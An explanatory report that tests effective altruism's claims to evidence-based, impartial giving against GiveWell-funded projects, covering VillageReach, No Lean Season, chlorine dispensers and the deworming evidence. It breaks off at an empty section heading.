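# Effective Altruism's Claims to Rationality and Impartiality, Tested Against the Projects It Has Funded

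## What does effective altruism claim about itself, and how can the claims be tested?

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who use evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then act on the answer. It began around 2009 to 2011 among philosophers and students at Oxford, inspired by a 1972 argument about a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone would wade in to save the child, even if it ruined their shoes. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer says that people in rich countries constantly pass such ponds, because a gift to the right charity could save a child they will never meet.

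*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines effective altruism as "the use of evidence and careful reasoning" to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, together with the use of the findings to improve the world. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, tentatively understands the good "in impartial welfarist terms", which means that it consists in how well lives go, with every life counting the same. The Centre, a charity that supports the movement without directing it, defines effective altruism more plainly in *What is effective altruism?* as "using evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit others". Neither definition includes a duty to give. They describe what people do once they have decided to give, so a record of spending can be used to test whether those people follow evidence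 and reason and whether they count every life the same.

The claim to rationality concerns method. MacAskill calls the movement science-aligned in a broad sense that includes surveys, theoretical models and careful argument. He considers it naive to rely only on randomised trials, since no trial could find the probability of human extinction in the next two centuries. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* adds the "scout mindset", which means looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas. The movement's introduction for newcomers, *Effective altruism in depth*, likens the whole project to the scientific method. People who make that comparison have promised to change course when studies go against them.

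MacAskill's chapter gives the claim to impartiality an exact form. If two worlds contain the same finite set of people and differ only in that a woman in Geneva and a woman in Guinea have exchanged their levels of wellbeing, the two worlds are equally good. The Centre goes further and rules out extra weight for those who resemble the giver or live nearby "in space or time". It adds, less confidently, that this often means working for people in poor countries, animals and future generations. The two sources also differ slightly in their aims, since the Centre speaks of helping those who need it most and MacAskill speaks of doing the most good per unit of resources. These aims conflict wherever the neediest people are also the most expensive to reach, and a funder can then follow either one and still call itself impartial.

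### The funders and their scale

GiveWell, a US charity evaluator founded in 2007, recommends and funds mostly global health programmes. Its short list of recommendations to donors, the top charities, is the movement's best-known product. Between February 2025 and January 2026 GiveWell approved 131 grants to 69 organisations, worth $418 million. It expects the grants whose main purpose was to prevent deaths to save an additional 86,000 lives. This figure is a forecast from a model, and the lives saved cannot be counted directly.

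Early in 2026 GiveWell planned to grant at least $500 million during the year. By the autumn, its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* put the expected total above $1 billion. From 2027 through 2032 GiveWell aims to put at least $2.5 billion of new money into malaria alone. The Global Fund (2026), which finances national programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, announced a first $55 million from a joint malaria scheme on 30 November, and the vaccine alliance Gavi expects up to $214 million from GiveWell for malaria vaccines.

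Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grant-maker, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its grants also go to causes that no trial can test, such as AI safety and pandemic prevention. During 2026 it raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) then announced the further $3.5 billion, of which $2 billion is for malaria. One couple's fortune will therefore fund a very large share of GiveWell's grants. Reid concedes that extra money makes the next grant less cost-effective,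 because the best opportunities are funded first.

### Four ideas behind the figures

In a randomised trial, researchers assign a programme by chance to some people or villages and compare them with the rest. *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wenar, 2024), by a philosopher critical of the movement, describes giving bed nets to half of the villages and treating the others as a control group. Because only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average in wealth, rainfall and everything else, so the nets caused any difference in deaths that is too large for chance to explain. The result holds for those villages in those years. A funder who relies on it a decade later in another country has to assume that it still applies, and has to check that the nets arrive and that people sleep under them. Funders check this with monitoring data, which are routine figures on how many people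 a programme reaches and which the charity itself often collects.

GiveWell's estimate of what a grant achieves depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a grant of $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or $3 a net. GiveWell thinks that 46 million of those nets would not otherwise reach anyone, so each additional net costs $6. It estimates that the grant will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Had GiveWell credited itself with all 92 million nets, its estimate of deaths averted would have roughly doubled and the cost of each would have halved. No one can observe the nets that other funders would have bought. *The life (only) you can save* (Sandefur 2024), a research proposal to GiveWell, asks why governments have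 not already done things that save lives so cheaply. The answer affects GiveWell's estimate, since a government that was about to act would have saved some of the same children.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the Centre's example, a 10% chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving five for certain, because its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives. By this reasoning, a funder may back a project that will probably fail. The Centre admits that in practice nobody supplies the probabilities, and that people who share the principle end up with very different strategies.

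GiveWell also compares bed nets with contraceptives or higher incomes, using a "multiple of cash". This is how many times more good a dollar does than under its benchmark, which was originally its estimate for giving poor households money without conditions. In 2025 a grant generally had to reach 8 times the benchmark, and the average was about 16. A 2026 grant of $10 million for contraceptives in low- and middle-income countries was estimated at roughly 19. The comparison needs value judgements as well as facts, since someone has to decide how much a death averted counts against a rise in income. The sources of the estimated benefit can also surprise donors. McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2023) point out in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* that GiveWell attributed 34% of the total benefit of bed nets to extra income the children would earn later in life.

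### One life in Guinea

In its best-known worked example, GiveWell (2021) followed $4,500 through six steps. The money was part of a $7.2 million grant that GiveWell had made in 2020 for nets in Guinea.

1. At about $4.50 each, the money bought and delivered 1,001 nets.
2. People used about 79% of them, or 795.
3. Each net in use covered 1.8 people on average, which makes 1,431 people.
4. Of those 1,431, about 12 would have died each year of any cause.
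5. The nets cut the yearly deaths from 12 to about 11.4. They lasted 2.1 years on average, and 0.6 × 2.1 gives about 1.3 deaths averted.
6. Because of the donation, other funders would move some of their money away from nets. Allowing for that brought the 1.3 down to 1.0.

GiveWell estimated that saving one life cost $4,500, with some 1,430 people sleeping under nets for each death averted. The steps in that calculation rest on different kinds of evidence. A charity can read the price of a net off its accounts, and surveyors can look for nets over beds. The fall from 12 deaths to 11.4 is a 5% change that nobody working in those villages could see, and the estimate comes from trials elsewhere. The last step is a judgement about how other donors behave, without which the cost would have been nearer $3,500. The calculation left out non-fatal illness, and including it would have made the nets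 look better. It also left out harm, which is Wenar's main complaint.

The current figures are in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025. They are averages for money that GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Charity | Cost of delivery | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | about $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
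| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | about $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | New Incentives | about $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Insecticide-treated nets | Against Malaria Foundation | about $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life with nets cost $4,500 on average in 2020, and the cost has since risen by about a fifth, as GiveWell had said it probably would. The case for giving abroad is still strong, because governments in countries like the US and Britain will typically spend over $1 million to save one life, about 180 times the current cost with nets. An error of two or three times in GiveWell's estimates would change which charity ranks first but would still leave a large gap.

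### The critics, and five tests

Philosophers such as Wenar and development specialists such as Sandefur doubt that figures like these describe the money's whole effect. Insiders such as McGuire and colleagues have also raised objections, which they entered in a contest GiveWell ran to attract criticism. On the left, Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026) finds excesses in the movement far worse than alarm about AI, and Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) describes a creed that lets Silicon Valley's rich justify their wealth.

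In September 2026 the Trump administration joined the critics of effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures had attacked the movement in public. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a government campaign for AI that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and a White House memo, quoted in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". The movement was by then recovering from the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been its most famous donor. Its warnings about AI had become a political issue just as its spending began to rise sharply.

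The White House memo objects to impartiality itself, and no record of funded projects will change the mind of someone who thinks families at home should come first. The other critics mostly say that the movement breaks its own rules, and evidence can settle much of that dispute.

A failed project does not by itself settle whether the claims are true, because a funder who reasons by expected value should expect some failures. The opposite danger is that no failure ever counts against the claims. The Centre says it is more confident in its principles than in most or all of the projects people pursue under them. This position is modest but also convenient, because any bad result can then be blamed on the project. The five questions that follow offer a fairer test by examining what the funders knew when they decided and what they did once they knew more.

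1. Do funders choose projects on good evidence? For nets, this means trials in comparable places and honest monitoring data. For a grant that no trial can test, it means reasons that the funder wrote down before paying, and that people who disagreed had a chance to attack.
2. Do they state their doubts? A single figure such as $4,500 conceals a range. The doubt has to reach the donor who reads the front page as well as the specialist who opens the spreadsheet.
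3. Do they count harms? Many harms are spillovers, effects on people who were not the programme's recipients. An impartial funder must give a death that a programme causes the same weight as a death it prevents, and cannot leave a harm out for being hard to measure while putting numbers on equally uncertain benefits.
4. Do decisions change when the evidence does? Withdrawn recommendations and smaller grants are the best sign, along with the time they took. GiveWell's lookbacks, in which it compares what it predicted for a past grant with what it now thinks happened, help only if money moves afterwards.
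5. Does money follow need rather than closeness to the funders? Lopsided spending is no proof of bias, since a dollar may simply do more in one place than in another. Closeness can be social as well as geographical, though, and a funder who pays friends, former colleagues or neighbouring institutions owes outsiders a better explanation than one who buys nets for strangers.

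## What happened when recommended charities were checked after the money was spent?

GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life saved in Guinea was a forecast, which could only be checked later. In three well-documented cases, follow-up checks revealed serious problems. VillageReach delivered vaccines to clinics in Mozambique, No Lean Season lent bus fares to farm workers in Bangladesh, and Dispensers for Safe Water installs chlorine tanks beside wells in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi.

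These are not typical grants. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's co-founder and chief executive, said in a GiveWell podcast recorded in February 2026 that results usually match expectations and that GiveWell renews most of its large grants. But GiveWell often judges results by the charities' own monitoring data, and for the chlorine dispensers those data overstated the number of users about threefold.

### VillageReach, 2009 to 2012

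Between 2002 and 2007 VillageReach ran a pilot project in Cabo Delgado, a province in northern Mozambique. Clinics there often ran out of vaccines, so the charity organised deliveries, and its field staff recorded each clinic's stocks on their monthly rounds. In 2008 VillageReach published an evaluation by Mark Kane, a retired vaccine specialist. Kane wrote that almost 80% of health centres had lacked at least one vaccine in 2004, and that in 2006 the figure was regularly below 1%. Vaccination had also risen further in Cabo Delgado than in neighbouring Niassa, where VillageReach did not work. The provinces had not been randomly assigned, so Niassa was only the closest substitute for a control group. GiveWell (2012) re-examined the project and noted that Kane had led a vaccine programme that was one of VillageReach's original funders.

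VillageReach was GiveWell's top-rated charity for 2009, 2010 and much of 2011, and received over $2 million as a result to extend the delivery system to the rest of the country. GiveWell moved other charities ahead of it in November 2011 only because it believed VillageReach had no short-term need for funds.

By then GiveWell had begun to check the evidence. In September 2011 it asked VillageReach for the raw data behind the chart of vaccine shortages, which it had not done in 2009. Its staff could rebuild the chart fairly closely, but they saw that it left out the many clinics with no records for some months. A missing record usually meant that the delivery team had not visited, so those clinics may well have been short of vaccine. Nearly half of 2006, the year of the near-zero figures, had a lot of missing data. That left about six months of good evidence that the system had almost ended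 shortages. The starting point also looked less severe than Kane's 80%, since GiveWell put the average before February 2005 at 53%.

VillageReach's programme manager, Leah Hasselback, said that field staff mostly missed clinics when rain had made the road impassable, and that they usually left the vaccines at the nearest clinic or handed them to a health worker at the point where they had to stop. The data partly support her, since shortages did not rise sharply after the months with gaps. GiveWell concluded that the chart was still fairly reliable.

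The rise in Niassa was a bigger problem. National survey figures that came out in 2010, after the evaluation, put it higher than Kane had. VillageReach did not work in Niassa, so something else had probably raised vaccination there, and it may also have done so in the neighbouring province where the charity did work. GiveWell looked for other causes. Staff at USAID, the US government's aid agency, first recalled that both provinces had spent an unusually large share of pooled donor money on immunisation, but later said they did not know whether this had happened. Irish Aid and the World Bank had paid for immunisation work in Niassa, which could explain the rise there without casting doubt on VillageReach. Vaccination rates stayed flat in most other provinces, which strengthens the charity's case unless the whole north had some advantage that nobody identified.

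GiveWell also checked whether vaccination coverage fell after VillageReach left in 2007 and its delivery system stopped, as it should have if the system had mattered. In the charity's own surveys, the share of one-year-olds with all their vaccinations was 87.8% in 2008 and 89.1% in 2010. A stricter measure, which also required a card showing that the vaccinations were given at the right ages and intervals, fell from 73.0% to either 57.9% or 48.8% (VillageReach printed both figures). Most of that fall came from children who had their injections too early or too close together, which better deliveries would not have prevented. In a national survey in 2011, however, coverage in Cabo Delgado was substantially lower than in 2008, while in Niassa it had kept rising. Hasselback pointed out that a new combined vaccine, 20 new health centres and several campaigns had reached Cabo Delgado in the meantime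 and could have kept rates up.

In *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012), GiveWell wrote that there were "too many unanswered (and perhaps unanswerable) questions" for strong confidence that the charity had caused the rise. It now judged that the Against Malaria Foundation and SCI, a deworming charity, would have been better choices even at the time it recommended VillageReach. Nobody showed that the project had failed, and the $2 million may have done a great deal of good, but the evidence behind the recommendation could not settle the question.

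GiveWell also published a log of its errors in the case. It had no record of asking VillageReach why vaccination had risen in Niassa, although a chart it reprinted in 2009 clearly showed the rise. Ian Turner, a donor, asked VillageReach about it in late 2009 before making a gift. VillageReach replied that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods, an explanation that would apply equally to Cabo Delgado. GiveWell now calls the general problem the "government interest confounder". A charity often arrives in a place just as the government starts to care about the same issue, and then gets credit for an improvement that the government may have caused.

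GiveWell said it was seriously considering recommending VillageReach again because the charity had been so open about its difficulties. According to a staff member's comment in 2013, GiveWell never did. VillageReach received another $62,000 or so in 2012 because of the earlier recommendation.

### No Lean Season, 2017 to 2019

The case for No Lean Season rested on randomised trials. In Rangpur, in northern Bangladesh, poor farm workers have little paid work between planting and the main rice harvest, roughly September to November, and many families skip meals. NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* traces the programme to Mushfiq Mobarak, a development economist at Yale, who suggested in 2008 that sending workers to jobs would be cheaper than bringing jobs to them. A household received an interest-free loan of 1,500 taka, about $18, if an adult member said they intended to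 leave and look for work. The loan covered a return journey and left a little for the family.

GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018) describes trials in 2008 and 2014 in which researchers found that the money raised migration, and that household income or consumption rose with it. In 2014, the share of households sending someone away rose from 34% to 77%, and according to NPR the migrants earned enough to give their families an extra meal a day. In a 2013 trial, which the researchers did not publish, they found no significant rise in migration, possibly because of political violence that year.

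Evidence Action, a charity that expands programmes with good trial results, adopted the idea. Good Ventures gave $250,000 in 2014 and about $2.7 million in three later grants. NPR reported that the charity raised $11 million to expand. It spent $0.9 million on the programme in 2016 and $3.1 million in 2017, including $0.76 million in loans, and recovered 91% of the money it lent. GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017, estimating that it did about five times as much good as unconditional cash.

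Another trial was already under way when GiveWell made that recommendation. Researchers from Yale, the London School of Economics, the University of California, Davis, and the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action ran it with Evidence Action during the 2017 season. The programme offered loans to 158,155 households that year, nearly ten times as many as in 2016. Evidence Action began sharing the results with GiveWell in July 2018. The researchers had found no effect on migration, calorie intake, food spending or income.

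GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* lists the explanations the researchers considered. The loan officers may have lent mostly to people who would have migrated anyway. It may have been a bad season, since severe floods had delayed the work in some areas. Or the programme may not work at that scale, because conditions had changed since 2008, neighbours who received no loan lost what borrowers gained, or the villages in the early trials were unusually receptive.

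The researchers thought the lending mistake most likely, and Mobarak explained to NPR how it could have happened. The local partner, a microfinance organisation, set each loan officer's target on the expectation of about 100,000 eligible people. Its staff found about 160,000, but nobody raised the targets. Officers who stopped at their target would have served only the first in the queue, who were "the people who are going to go anyway". If Mobarak is right, better management could have saved the programme. If the floods were to blame, some seasons will always fail, as 2013 had, and the average benefit is lower than GiveWell had assumed.

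GiveWell had based its earlier estimate on the villages in the 2014 trial where researchers offered money to about 70% of eligible households, because they most resembled the programme at scale. Those villages also had the highest migration rate in any of the three trials. GiveWell assumed the programme would achieve 80% of the effect measured there, a mild discount given that one of the three trials had found no effect. After the 2017 results, GiveWell cut that figure to 40%, which halved the estimated cost-effectiveness. In November 2018 it took No Lean Season off its list with the agreement of Evidence Action, which had already stopped raising money for the programme. Evidence Action planned one more large trial, in the 2018 season, without lending targets.

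A different problem ended the programme before that trial was complete. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, Evidence Action's staff in Bangladesh reported in February 2019 that the local partner had told them its government licences were improperly granted, that an official had asked for a bribe to fix this, and that it wanted permission to pay. Evidence Action ended the contract and hired the law firm DLA Piper to investigate. The partner supplied incomplete financial records and declined interviews. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* says that the investigators could not corroborate any bribe, but found that some of the charity's staff had obtained about $400 for a consultant after the finance team had told them that such payments were against the rules.

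Evidence Action closed No Lean Season in June 2019. It estimated that rebuilding the programme with a new partner could take one or two years, and after the 2017 results it no longer thought the effort worthwhile. Five migrants from borrowing households had died in an accident in Cumilla that January, but neither Evidence Action nor GiveWell gave this as a reason for the closure. GiveWell had its share of the unspent money moved to Deworm the World, another Evidence Action programme. The former partner still held some of the loan funds and had not agreed to return them.

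The checking worked better in this case than in the other two. Evidence Action took part in a trial that could end its own programme, reported the bad result, and lost GiveWell's recommendation within a year of receiving it. GiveWell could have done better still by waiting a few months for the results of a trial it knew was in progress.

### Chlorine dispensers, 2022 to 2026

Evidence Action also ran the programme in the largest of the three cases, which involved chlorine dispensers. A dispenser is a tank with a valve, placed beside a shared well or pump. People turn the valve to put a dose of chlorine into a jerrycan before filling it, and the chlorine kills germs on the way home. Village volunteers, whom the charity calls promoters, look after the dispensers and encourage their neighbours to use them.

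The initial evidence included research in Kenya between 2008 and 2011, which showed that people were five times as likely to treat their water from a dispenser as with packaged chlorine. In 2021 the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer and colleagues pooled the trials of water treatment and found that it cut child deaths by nearly a quarter. GiveWell was more cautious, partly because less diarrhoea alone would not easily explain so large a fall. It now estimates a reduction of about 6% in the programme's areas, where many people do not use the chlorine, but considers 3% or 10% also reasonable.

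GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* describes a grant of up to $64.7 million that GiveWell recommended in January 2022 and Coefficient Giving paid for. The grant included $48.8 million to maintain and expand the programme, and $15.9 million to close it in an orderly way if GiveWell later withdrew its support. GiveWell estimated that the grant would do six to seven times as much good as giving people cash. This was below its usual bar of eight times, but it was considering grants between five and eight at the time. It included about $8 million for Kenya, where its estimate was only about four times, because the Kenyan office supported the work in the other two countries. GiveWell thought the charity's monitoring data were already strong and expected high-quality data from the grant.

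Installation went almost exactly to plan. GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, compares the grant with the original forecasts. By the end of 2023 the charity had installed about 24,000 new dispensers and was running about 53,000 in total, compared with a projected 51,000, and had spent 8% less than budgeted. Its routine monitoring indicated that 5.1 million people a year were drinking treated water, 9% more than forecast.

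The first sign of trouble came from a study of how chlorination affects child deaths. The Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago was following up an older trial in western Kenya, partly with GiveWell's money, and some of its villages were also in Evidence Action's area. When the lab and the charity compared data in March 2024, the lab's figures implied only a third as many chlorine users as the charity's in the villages both had covered. The comparison was weak because the lab had used different methods and done much of its fieldwork during the Covid pandemic, but the gap was too large to ignore.

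In late 2024 Evidence Action tested its own numbers in 69 Kenyan villages. Its monitoring staff carried out their usual survey, while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. The charity had undercounted people with access to a dispenser by about 11% but greatly overcounted those who used one. It cut its estimate of household use in Kenya from 44% to about 24%, and its estimate of users from 898,000 to 566,000, a fall of roughly 40%. It warned that the results varied with the method. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, has since put the gap in the household census at about 60%. The charity decided to phase out 56% of its Kenyan dispensers, citing lower child mortality in those counties as well as lower use.

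When GiveWell reviewed the grant in September 2025, it had no direct evidence from Uganda or Malawi, where most of the money had gone. It assumed that use in those countries was 25% lower than it had believed, an adjustment it called extremely rough, and so lowered its estimate of the grant's value from seven times that of cash to five. The estimate for Kenya, the only country where anyone had measured the overcount, stayed at four, apparently because other changes to the model offset it. For example, GiveWell now thought that only 10% of Kenyan households would have treated their water without the programme, down from 22%, which raised the estimated benefit per user.

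By then surveyors were at work in the other two countries. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys* describes a grant of about $926,000 to the Chicago lab and Innovations for Poverty Action to survey about 5,100 households in 100 villages in Malawi and 60 in Uganda. The surveyors listed every household and tested drinking water. They then repeated Evidence Action's own monitoring procedure in the same villages, to see whether the procedure or the people carrying it out had caused the error. Innovations for Poverty Action had run the programme until Evidence Action took it over in 2013, but the findings were still unfavourable.

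The surveyors found fewer than 2 million users in Uganda and Malawi, where GiveWell had believed there were 5 million. The 5 million figure seems imprecise, since the *Lookback* gives 5.1 million for all three countries in 2023. The charity's own summary, Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, gives a percentage instead of a user count, reporting that 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than its monitoring had indicated.

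| | Forecast, January 2022 | Review, September 2025 | After the Uganda and Malawi surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.7 million in three countries | 3.7 million in three countries | under 2 million in Uganda and Malawi |
| Multiple of cash | about 7 | about 5 | about 2, for a renewal in Uganda and Malawi |
| Deaths averted over the whole grant | about 9,000 | about 7,600 | no new total |

GiveWell gave no new total for deaths averted when it announced the survey results, but a rough one can be worked out by assuming that deaths averted are proportional to the number of users. GiveWell's estimate of 7,600 assumed that Uganda and Malawi had 75% of the users in the monitoring data, but the surveyors found about 30%. The figure for those two countries therefore drops to 30/75, or 40%, of GiveWell's estimate. Kenya accounts for only a small part of the total, so the grant as a whole would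 have averted roughly 3,000 to 4,000 deaths, at a cost of perhaps $14,000 to $20,000 each, compared with the $5,500 that GiveWell now estimates for bed nets. This comparison somewhat understates the dispensers' value, since GiveWell attributed only about half of their benefit to deaths averted, and the rest to children's later development and lower medical costs.

### How the count went wrong

Evidence Action checked its dispensers about every three months. A surveyor arrived unannounced at a randomly chosen water point and asked the promoter to list the households that used it. The surveyor then picked four of those households at random and asked each for a sample of its stored drinking water. A chemical added to the sample turned the water pink if it contained chlorine, and a deeper pink meant more chlorine. The surveyor matched the color to a wheel of printed shades to read the concentration.

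The palest shade on the colour wheel stands for 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the only reading below it is zero. In the independent survey about 40% of all positive readings were exactly 0.2, which means many households counted as users because someone saw a very faint pink. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* notes that light and background change how the colour looks. Crossett watched surveyors in India and found that the reflection of a red shirt made the water hard to judge. Digital meters are more accurate, but the wheels cost about 80% less. In 2025 Evidence Action began to require a photograph of every test, and the recorded rate of chlorination fell by 20 percentage points.

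The way households were chosen made the monitoring even less reliable. Promoters, whose job was to encourage use of the dispensers, drew up the lists of households. Surveyors chose from them on paper, so nobody could check afterwards whether they had visited the households they chose. If no one was home, a surveyor with a daily quota may have gone next door. In Evidence Action's monitoring, 66% of households said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey.

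Supervisors telephoned 5% to 10% of the households, and the charity analysed locations and times from its electronic records. These checks could confirm that a surveyor had visited, but not that the water was pink. The surveyors were Evidence Action employees who worked alongside the people running the programme, and the charity now regards this lack of independence as the main failure. Hassenfeld said there was no fraud, and nothing in the published accounts points to any. Crossett described five or six small errors that all skewed the results in the same direction.

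Poor monitoring let the low use go unnoticed, but other problems caused it. About 30% of the dispensers sampled had no chlorine, and Evidence Action has not fully established why. Some families chose not to treat their water even when the dispenser at the well worked. The charity thinks this reluctance, partly due to taste and smell, is the larger problem, and better management may not fix it.

### The decision not to renew, and the withdrawal

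In the spring of 2026, GiveWell (2026) told donors that it had followed up the early warnings with independent surveys and would not renew the funding in Uganda and Malawi. A renewal would have done about twice as much good as cash, below GiveWell's bar for a grant of eight times. GiveWell had already decided in August 2024 to let its Kenyan funding lapse, mainly because its bar had risen.

Evidence Action's own limit for preventing the loss of one year of healthy life is $690, half the average income per person in the countries where it works. Under the new figures, the cost was $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the best part of the Ugandan programme. The charity is therefore closing all of its roughly 16,200 dispensers in Malawi over 24 months. In Uganda it is leaving Jinja and Kamuli but keeping the areas around Mbale and Bugiri, which make up 55% of the programme there. It expects about 470,000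 people in those areas to use the dispensers, which it estimates will prevent 280 child deaths a year. Elsewhere, hundreds of thousands of people who use the dispensers will lose them unless governments or villages take over the upkeep, as several Kenyan county health departments have promised to do.

GiveWell defends the original grant as reasonable given what it knew in 2022, but regards its oversight of the grant as a mistake. It had read Evidence Action's monitoring procedures before making the grant, and had suggested changes that the charity adopted. It had allowed for only 10% overcounting. Hassenfeld said GiveWell should obviously have paid for a survey early, since the one that settled the question cost about $900,000 and the grant was $65 million. He blamed a shortage of staff and the lack of other funders to learn from. The staff shortage was no doubt real, but the procedures had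 relied from the beginning on a subjective test read by the charity's own employees, which misled everyone. More than two years passed between the first Kenyan warning, which Crossett dates to late 2023, and the decision in Uganda and Malawi. Hassenfeld argued that a decision affecting so many people justified waiting for better data.

GiveWell now pays for outside surveys in all its recent safe water grants. It is also considering a pilot of dispensers in northern Nigeria, where far more children die of disease, so even low use might be worth paying for. There are similar doubts about in-line chlorination, which doses water automatically in piped systems. Evidence Action monitored it in Uganda and Malawi in the same way, and the first results from the independent survey again suggest fewer users than the charity had estimated. Evidence Action believes that its other large programmes, including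 Deworm the World, do not carry a similar level of risk, and outside experts will review the monitoring of all of them during 2026. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports stricter checks at some of its top charities too. Helen Keller Intl, for example, must now have 10% of households independently checked. The report adds that important gaps remain in how GiveWell follows up worrying data.

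## Was funding deworming a reasonable bet or a mistake?

VillageReach, No Lean Season and the chlorine dispensers each disappointed GiveWell after it had recommended them. Deworming is different because by 2015 GiveWell thought the programmes probably did little, yet it kept funding them. *A can of worms* (Dupret, McGuire and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at over $163 million since 2010. One recipient was SCI, which GiveWell decided in 2012 it should have recommended ahead of VillageReach.

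Mass deworming means giving pills that kill parasitic worms to every child in an area where worms are common. Programs don't test the children first because a test costs more than the treatment, which costs between $0.50 and $1 per person. Albendazole or mebendazole kills the intestinal worms that spread through soil, and praziquantel kills the parasites that cause schistosomiasis. Side effects are thought to be minor, although some parents in Tanzania rioted over one campaign. The pills certainly kill worms, but there is dispute over whether this helps children with light infections, who often have no symptoms.

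### The Kenyan school trial

Most of the case for a lasting benefit rests on one trial in Busia, in western Kenya, which the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published in 2004. They divided 75 primary schools into three groups, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001, and compared the schools already receiving pills with those still waiting. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming charities Comprehensive Summary* stresses that every group was eventually treated. The later follow-ups therefore compare children who had more deworming with children who had, on average, about 2.4 years less.

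Miguel and Kremer assigned whole schools to treatment because worms spread from child to child. If they had treated half of each class, the other half would also have caught fewer worms, and the comparison would have understated the benefit. The same thing can happen between schools, so they also estimated the effect of having many treated pupils nearby. They reported that absence fell by about a quarter in the treated schools and that untreated children benefited too, including some in neighbouring schools, but they found no improvement in test scores.

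### The 2015 dispute

In 2015 a team led by Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey, at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, published two re-analyses of the trial's data. Green (2022), in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, summarises their findings as errors and missing data that seemed to undermine the result. One error was in the code that counted neighbouring schools. After the team corrected it, the attendance gain in the more distant schools disappeared, but the gain in the treated schools remained. The second re-analysis treated the trial's two years separately and found much weaker evidence. Miguel, Kremer and a colleague replied that the spillovers to the nearest schools remained after the correction, and that splitting the data in two had removed much of its statistical power. The dispute, which took place largely online, became known as the "worm wars".

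The critics also doubted that the drugs had caused the rise in attendance, because treated schools had received health lessons as well as pills. According to GiveWell's notes (2016), they argued that if the pills were responsible, pupils who took them should have attended more often than schoolmates who missed them. Macartan Humphreys, a political scientist who re-analysed the data, had found essentially no effect in a child's second year of treatment. The effect of a lesson or of being observed might fade in this way.

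In 2015, Cochrane, a network that pools medical trials, reviewed 45 trials, one of them with over a million children, and found that treating whole populations did little or nothing for average weight, haemoglobin or school performance. This may partly be because most pupils in some schools had no worms, so weight gains among the few who did can disappear in the school's average. In trials that treat only infected children, the children do gain weight. Another group of researchers reported in 2016 that mass treatment did raise weight in the short term.

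GiveWell had checked the later earnings study from the same trial, but a staff member admitted in 2016 that the check had missed problems the outside team found in the original study. The trial's researchers had at first declined to release the earnings data because the paper had not yet been accepted. GiveWell still thought the evidence was good enough to act on. In a December 2016 post, it cited the statistician John Tukey, who in 1955 had distinguished between judging what is true and deciding what to do about it. Cochrane's reviewers only judge what is true, because their handbook tells them not to make recommendations, but a donor has to decide what to do even when the truth is unsettled.

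### The earnings follow-up

Researchers traced the Busia pupils as adults about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Joan Hamory, Miguel, Kremer and others published the twenty-year results in 2021. People who had received two to three extra years of deworming consumed 14% more and earned 13% more per hour. If these effects are real and hold elsewhere, deworming is among the best things a donor can fund.

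There are reasons to be careful with the figure. *Deworming and decay* (McGuire, Dupret and Plant, 2022) noted that the gains in earnings and consumption were not statistically significant in the preliminary data that GiveWell used. It is also hard to see how the pills could have raised incomes so much when they had so little visible effect on health or test scores. Other evidence slightly strengthens the case for long-term benefits. Test scores were higher in Ugandan parishes that had taken part in an earlier deworming trial, and incomes rose in parts of the American South after deworming campaigns in the early twentieth century, although those areas were not randomly assigned.

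Worm infections in Busia were also unusually heavy in 1998. GiveWell's *Deworming might have huge impact, but might have close to zero impact*, from July 2016, estimates that they were four to five times as heavy as in the areas where its recommended charities worked. Flooding from El Niño had made them heavier. If worms do lasting damage only above some level of infection, few of the children now taking the pills would be above it.

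### The discount and the sum

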